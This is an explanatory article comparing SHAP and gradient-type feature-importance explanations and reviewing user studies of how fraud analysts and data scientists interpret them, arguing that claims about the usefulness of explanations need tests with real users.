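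Weerts specializes in ablation-based techniques, which measure a feature's importance by removing it. In her example, the technique replaces a 25-year-old's age with every other possible age, and the average change in the prediction measures how much it matters that this person is 25. SHAP belongs to this family because it compares predictions with and without knowledge of a feature's value.

Collaris specializes in gradient-based techniques, which measure how the prediction changes when a value changes very slightly, for example if the person were a little older or younger. LIME, a well-known method from 2016, works in a similar way. It generates many variants of the case, gets the model's prediction for each one, and fits a simple linear model that gives the most weight to the variants closest to the original case. The slopes are the importance scores.

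The two kinds of score can even have opposite signs. Imagine an insurer's model that uses only a driver's age. It predicts a 10% risk of an accident at age 25, and the risk falls by 0.2 percentage points with each extra year. The average customer is 45 and has a risk of 6%. The table compares this driver with the payment of $50,000 from the earlier example:

| Case | Ablation-type importance | Gradient-type importance |
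|---|---|---|
| Driver aged 25 | +4 percentage points | −0.2 percentage points per year |
| Payment of $50,000 | +0.70 | 0 |

Both numbers for the driver are correct, because being 25 raises the predicted risk above average and getting older lowers it. But someone who reads "age: +4" as a gradient will wrongly conclude that risk increases with age. The payment's amount accounts for the whole gap between its score and the base value, but a slightly smaller payment would get the same score.

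### What the data scientists expected

According to Cursor, many respondents had expectations that didn't match what the techniques do. Some expected importance scores to combine both types, which Collaris calls "totally incompatible". The amount of the payment, for example, needs a score of 0.70 to account for the prediction but zero to describe the effect of a small change.

The survey paper also described properties that importance techniques can have. *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* (Collaris, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a later comparison of charts, summarizes three of them. Additivity means that the scores split the prediction into one share per feature. Proportionality follows from additivity and means that a reader can work out the prediction from the scores (for SHAP, after adding the base value). SHAP has this property, but LIME doesn't. Actionability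 means that a small change to an important feature will change the prediction. LIME scores are actionable, but SHAP values sometimes aren't, as with the $50,000 payment.

These differences matter most when someone acts on a score. A customer who learns that their income was the main reason for a rejected loan may assume that earning slightly more would help. That is a reasonable inference about the model if the score is a gradient-type score, but it may be false if the score is a SHAP value.

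In alert processing, misreading a SHAP value can make a good explanation look absurd. In the school experiment, the number of absences had a SHAP value of 0.08 for one alert, which means that this pupil's absences raised the predicted chance of passing, probably because the pupil had missed few classes. A participant who read the value as a gradient would have thought that missing more classes raised the predicted chance of passing, and might have rejected a sound prediction. Nobody has shown that this happened, and the participants had a basic knowledge of SHAP, but the survey makes it harder to assume that basic knowledge is enough.

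With 34 respondents, the survey can show that some working data scientists have these misunderstandings, but not how common they are. If half of the respondents had held some belief, the margin of error would be about 17 percentage points. The survey also measured expectations rather than decisions, so it doesn't show how often a wrong idea of importance leads to a wrong conclusion about a model.

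Weerts and Collaris think the misunderstandings persist partly because the techniques come in convenient Python packages, and data scientists follow many others in importing them. The field is also growing fast and has many beginners, and even some researchers who work on explanation methods think the two types are the same. Weerts says people tend to assume the output is right when it looks logical, and otherwise look for far-fetched reasons or attribute it to the model's complexity. If she is right, people rarely notice that they have misread a score.

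Collaris wants data scientists to remain responsible for explanations and to check them before passing them on to people with less expertise, such as staff at an insurance company. This is sensible, but the survey suggests that data scientists sometimes misunderstand the techniques. The paper therefore includes a list of points for them to consider, and Weerts says they should first ask which technique a decision requires. A fraud analyst who wants to know why a payment scored so high needs an ablation-type score. To find out whether a slightly smaller payment would have escaped detection, someone needs to see what happens when the amount changes.

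A program can also show both kinds of information separately. ExplainExplore, another tool from Collaris's thesis, does this in a diabetes example that TU/e describes. One panel shows how much each feature contributed to a person's predicted risk of 28%, with skin thickness, blood glucose and body mass index as the main factors. A second panel shows how the result responds to small changes in the values, and a third shows the contributions for other people in the data. If skin thickness matters a lot at one value and hardly at all at a slightly higher one, the user has a reason to doubt the explanation. The paper on the fraud tool suggests a similar extension as future work. The tool's plot would also show altered copies of the alert that the model would no longer flag, so that analysts could see how close the case was to the model's dividing line.

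## Do claims about explanations need user studies?

If even data scientists misread importance scores, a method with sound mathematics can still fail its users. In their 2019 test of SHAP, Weerts and colleagues wrote that people have to interpret explanations, so "a strong but solely theoretical foundation is no guarantee for utility". They concluded that researchers should test explanations with real users and not rely on intuitions about what will help.

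We know Pechenizkiy's position from papers he co-wrote. According to the biography for his 2019 talk in Cairo, a related aim of his work at Eindhoven University of Technology is to demonstrate the "ecological validity in practice" of new methods, meaning that they work under real conditions. The biography doesn't discuss user studies.

### The argument in four steps

1. An explanation helps with alert processing only if people decide better, faster or with less effort when they see it. This follows from the purpose of the explanation and needs no experiment.
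2. Formal measures can't tell us whether people will do so. The evidence supports this for how clear people find an explanation and how confident they feel, but nobody has properly tested it for accuracy.
3. Researchers' expectations and users' own ratings are poor substitutes for measured performance. Several studies support this, although ratings are sometimes informative.
4. A claim that an explanation helps people with a task therefore needs a test in which people do that task. The evidence supports this too, but it also shows that an unrealistic test can give the wrong answer.

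### The same fraud analysts, tested twice

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations on three professional fraud analysts, who reviewed real payments to an online retailer. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then the data with the model's score, and finally the data, the score and an explanation. The explanation listed the six most important features according to SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, an explanation method for models built from decision trees. The researchers balanced the sample so that half of the payments were fraudulent.

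Accuracy fell from 62% to 51% when the analysts saw the score and recovered to about 60% when they also saw SHAP values. Jesus and colleagues report that this apparent gain from SHAP wasn't statistically significant, even at their lenient threshold of 0.10. Based on their figures, a 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about zero to 18 percentage points. A follow-up paper, *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, nevertheless describes the gain as statistically significant.

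For the follow-up in 2022, the researchers recruited the same three analysts and gave them payments they hadn't seen. They restored the real fraud rate of 15%, let the analysts escalate difficult cases, and used 500 payments in each condition. They also added two kinds of fake explanation. One listed random features, and the other listed irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp.

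Accuracy is a poor measure when only 15% of payments are fraudulent, because an analyst who approved everything would be right about 85% of the time. The researchers therefore calculated the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions would lose. They counted an approved fraud as a loss of three times the payment's value, and a rejected honest payment as a loss of 0.8 times its value, to reflect the chance of losing the sale and the smaller chance of losing the customer for good. Approving everything would lose roughly 13% of revenue, assuming that frauds and honest payments have the same average value.

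| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 | Seconds per payment, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 |
| Data, score and random features | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62 |

In 2022, SHAP didn't measurably improve the analysts' decisions compared with the score alone, and the analysts took 16 seconds longer per payment (p = 0.01). About 6 of those seconds come from a few more escalations, which the researchers counted as ten extra minutes each. LIME and TreeInterpreter didn't improve decisions either. The analysts did about as well with fake explanations that showed random features as with SHAP, but they saw the fake ones last and may have learned to ignore explanations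 by then.

These results agree with the 2019 finding, and this time the participants were real fraud analysts doing something close to their usual work. The results don't rule out a moderate benefit. If we treat the decisions as independent, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 5 points of accuracy to a gain of 4.5. The three analysts were the merchant's whole team for this work, so we can't tell from the study how other analysts would do. Unlike in their normal work, they also got no feedback on their mistakes during the experiment. With feedback, they might have learned when to trust an explanation.

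The two experiments differed most in the effect of the score itself, which lowered accuracy in 2021 and raised it in 2022, even though the analysts and merchant were the same. The researchers suggest that the artificial fraud rate may be one reason. Analysts who expect few frauds will approve too many payments when half of them are fraudulent, and in 2021 the analysts caught at most 36% of the frauds in any condition. A bank that relied on the 2021 result might have hidden a useful score from its staff.

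Other user studies can mislead for different reasons. The 2022 paper discusses an experiment by Lundberg and colleagues in which five anaesthesiologists predicted dangerously low blood oxygen during surgery. They did better with a model and its SHAP values than with their own knowledge alone, but nobody tested them with the model and no SHAP values, so we can't tell whether the SHAP values helped. Buçinca and colleagues, also cited there, found that how well people predict a model's output from an explanation doesn't predict how well they use it in a real decision. This finding is a reason to be cautious about simplified tasks in general, including the ones Weerts and colleagues gave their students, although those students at least had to judge whether the model was right.

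### Eight versions of the Shapley value

The SHAP formula uses the model's output with some features unknown, but most models can't run with missing values, so a program has to fill the gaps. It can use zeros, averages, values from other cases in the data, or values from cases similar to the one being explained. Each choice gives different SHAP values for the same prediction.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight such versions. Its 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. The cases came from five data sets on maternal health, income, card fraud and two kinds of credit. Participants saw the model's score and a bar chart of the four most important features, with a short written reason for each. A control condition left out the chart and reasons. Participants decided whether the case was a risk,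 rated their confidence and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing.

None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy. In the most favourable estimate, a version multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.19 (95% confidence interval about 0.8 to 1.7), so a useful gain is still possible. However, three versions raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by about 50% to 60%. The abstract says explanations "consistently" increased confidence, but the detailed results single out only those three.

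The researchers also scored all eight versions with formal measures. For one measure, they removed features from a case, starting with the most important, and checked how quickly the model became uncertain. The version that filled the gaps with zeros scored best on this test, but the odds of its explanations being rated clear were 43% below average. Another version concentrated the importance on the fewest features, which researchers often assume makes an explanation easier to read. Its odds of a "clear" rating were 32% below average.

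This is good evidence that formal scores don't predict how clear people find an explanation. It doesn't show whether the scores predict better decisions, because no version clearly improved decisions. Testing that would require a task where some explanations help and others don't.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that higher confidence without higher accuracy creates a risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The worry is reasonable, but the study doesn't report whether people accepted more of the model's mistakes, which would be a more direct sign of this bias. In the 2022 experiment, the analysts felt more confident in their decisions with LIME and TreeInterpreter, but they escalated about as many payments as before.

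Sérgio Jesus and Pedro Bizarro of Feedzai co-wrote all three papers, so the papers' agreement is weaker evidence than three results from unconnected groups would be. But Feedzai sells fraud detection software, so it has little obvious reason to want explanations to fail.

### Expectations and ratings

Researchers' predictions about explanations have often been wrong. Weerts and colleagues expected SHAP to improve alert processing, and the team behind the 2022 fraud experiment expected explanations to make analysts faster and more accurate. Collaris and colleagues expected more elaborate charts to beat plain bar charts in their 2026 comparison of SHAP charts, which Pechenizkiy didn't co-write.

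They tested this in two online studies with 546 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Each participant saw two kinds of chart explaining the predicted price of a house and answered nine questions about each. In a waterfall plot, every bar starts where the previous one ended, so the chart shows how the shares add up from the base value to the prediction. Bar charts did about as well as waterfall plots overall, even though some questions were about adding up the shares. Force plots, which show positive and negative shares pushing against each other, did worse in the first study. The second study used redesigned force plots and found only weak evidence that they did as well as the other charts.

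The same participants also made the mistake found in the 2022 survey of data scientists. When asked what would happen to the price if a feature's value increased, 91% predicted a rise or a fall, although SHAP values alone can't answer that question. Collaris and colleagues think many of them used common sense, for example that more crime must lower the price of a house. If so, they were describing the housing market rather than the model. The study tested only whether people understood the charts, so we don't know whether any of them would help someone notice a wrong prediction.

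Asking users whether an explanation is good is easier than measuring what they do with it. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) used chess puzzles to test whether asking is enough. Online workers practised on up to ten puzzles, and when they made a wrong move, a program recommended the right one. One group got no explanation, another got an empty one, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third got the reason, for example that the move attacked the king and a rook at once. Everyone then tried up to five puzzles without help.

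The researchers scored each puzzle by the number of moves and the time taken. The group with real reasons averaged 0.129 on the test, and the group with empty explanations averaged 0.102 (p = 0.024). For a puzzle solved in the minimum of two moves, these scores correspond to about 30 and 48 seconds. The survey afterwards would not have revealed this gap on its own, because it found no significant difference between the groups in satisfaction or in how well they thought the program explained its moves.

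The experiment has several weaknesses. Shymanski and colleagues dropped 163 of the 371 test attempts because they were incomplete, too slow or full of mistakes, and the explanations may have affected which attempts were kept. The group given real reasons didn't do significantly better than the group given no explanation. People wrote the explanations by hand to teach chess, so the results are weak evidence about SHAP. But they show that an explanation can affect satisfaction and performance differently.

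The fraud analysts' ratings had the opposite problem. The analysts rated random and irrelevant explanations much lower for information quality, but their decisions were about as good as with real explanations. Ratings can therefore miss differences in performance or suggest differences that aren't there. They can still be informative, as in the house-price study, where people who found a chart more informative also answered more questions correctly. But researchers can't tell whether ratings reflect performance without measuring performance too.

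### What users can't see

The best argument for formal measures is that users can't check whether an explanation is faithful, meaning it correctly describes how the model works. An analyst sees the explanation but not the calculation behind it. Kim, Maathuis and Sent (2024), in *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*, point out that people can find an incorrect explanation understandable and trustworthy. The analysts did equally well with random features, so measuring decisions doesn't solve this problem.

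In *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification* (2025), Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues evaluate explanations mainly with formal measures. They trained a neural network to separate important from irrelevant security alerts at Tallinn University of Technology, and explained 2,000 of its predictions with four methods. To measure faithfulness, they replaced random groups of features with neutral values and checked whether the change in the model's output matched the importance of those features. The correlation was 0.76 for DeepLIFT, a method designed for neural networks, but only 0.40 for SHAP, a difference that a survey of analysts could not have revealed.

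A high faithfulness score doesn't show that DeepLIFT would help an analyst because, as with SHAP, the prediction being explained may be wrong. Formal measures can also rank methods differently. In the same study, Integrated Gradients gave the simplest explanations but the least faithful ones. Which property matters more depends on what people will do with the explanation.

Kalakoti and colleagues did involve security analysts, who named five features they considered essential for judging an alert. On average, DeepLIFT recovered about 68% of these features and SHAP 47%. The researchers take this overlap as validation, but judging explanations by whether they match analysts' expectations again risks confirmation bias. The network also misclassified only 15 of 4,000 test alerts, so there were very few mistakes that an explanation could reveal.

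A developer needs a formal test to show that an explanation matches the model, and a study with analysts to show that it helps them. An explanation that fails the formal test is a poor candidate for the more expensive user study.

### The cost of testing people

Formal measures also save analysts' time and are easy to repeat. Reviewing 2,000 alerts with each of four explanation methods, at a minute per alert, would take analysts more than 130 hours. A computer can calculate the scores instead, and another group can run the same code on new data.

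User studies are often too small or too different from one another to add up to much. Kim and colleagues reviewed 73 papers, which contained 77 user studies. The 26 studies with expert users had 24 participants on average, and the smallest had two. Only 19 of the papers used an evaluation framework that any other paper in the review also used. Just 20 of the 77 studies measured how well people did the task, while 46 measured trust in the system. (The reviewers searched for papers that mentioned trust, which probably inflates the second number.)

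These figures are a good reason to be sceptical of existing user studies, but they don't make formal measures any better at predicting decisions. They also show that "tested with users" often means the researchers asked people for their opinion, whereas the 2019 argument was for a different kind of test.

A proper test may also be cheaper than it seems for an organisation that already employs analysts. A bank would need about 2,400 reviews with explanations and 2,400 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 82% to 85% (more if decisions by the same analyst are similar). At a minute each, that is about 80 hours of work. A bank with 10,000 alerts a month could collect the data during normal operations by showing explanations for a random half of the alerts. The main difficulty would be finding out which decisions were correct, because a bank may never learn whether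 a payment it rejected was legitimate. Cost is a much more serious obstacle for a university group without access to analysts.

### Debugging and audit

Many people want explanations for purposes other than processing alerts. Kalakoti and colleagues list several in security work: complying with regulations, reconstructing an attack afterwards, finding out why a system keeps flagging harmless activity, and deciding which data to collect. A developer who notices that a fraud model relies on a meaningless customer number can fix the model once and improve thousands of later decisions. An experiment that counts correct decisions on single alerts would not measure this benefit.

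This objection limits what we can conclude from the studies of fraud analysts, which give no reason to stop using SHAP for debugging. But a claim that SHAP helps developers find faults is also a claim about people, and researchers can test it, for example by planting faults in a model and comparing how many faults developers find with and without SHAP. Weerts and colleagues cite two similar experiments. Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether explanations help people recognise which of several classifiers will work in the real world. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who could see a model's inner workings were worse at detecting its mistakes on unusual cases.

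Audits need evidence from both formal measures and user studies. An auditor who wants a record of which features moved a score can use a formal measure to check that the record is accurate. But Kim and colleagues note that European data protection law also requires companies to give people affected by automated decisions "meaningful information about the logic involved". A formal measure can't show whether a list of SHAP values is meaningful to a customer whose payment the bank has blocked. The bank would have to ask customers what they think the list means and check their answers against the model.
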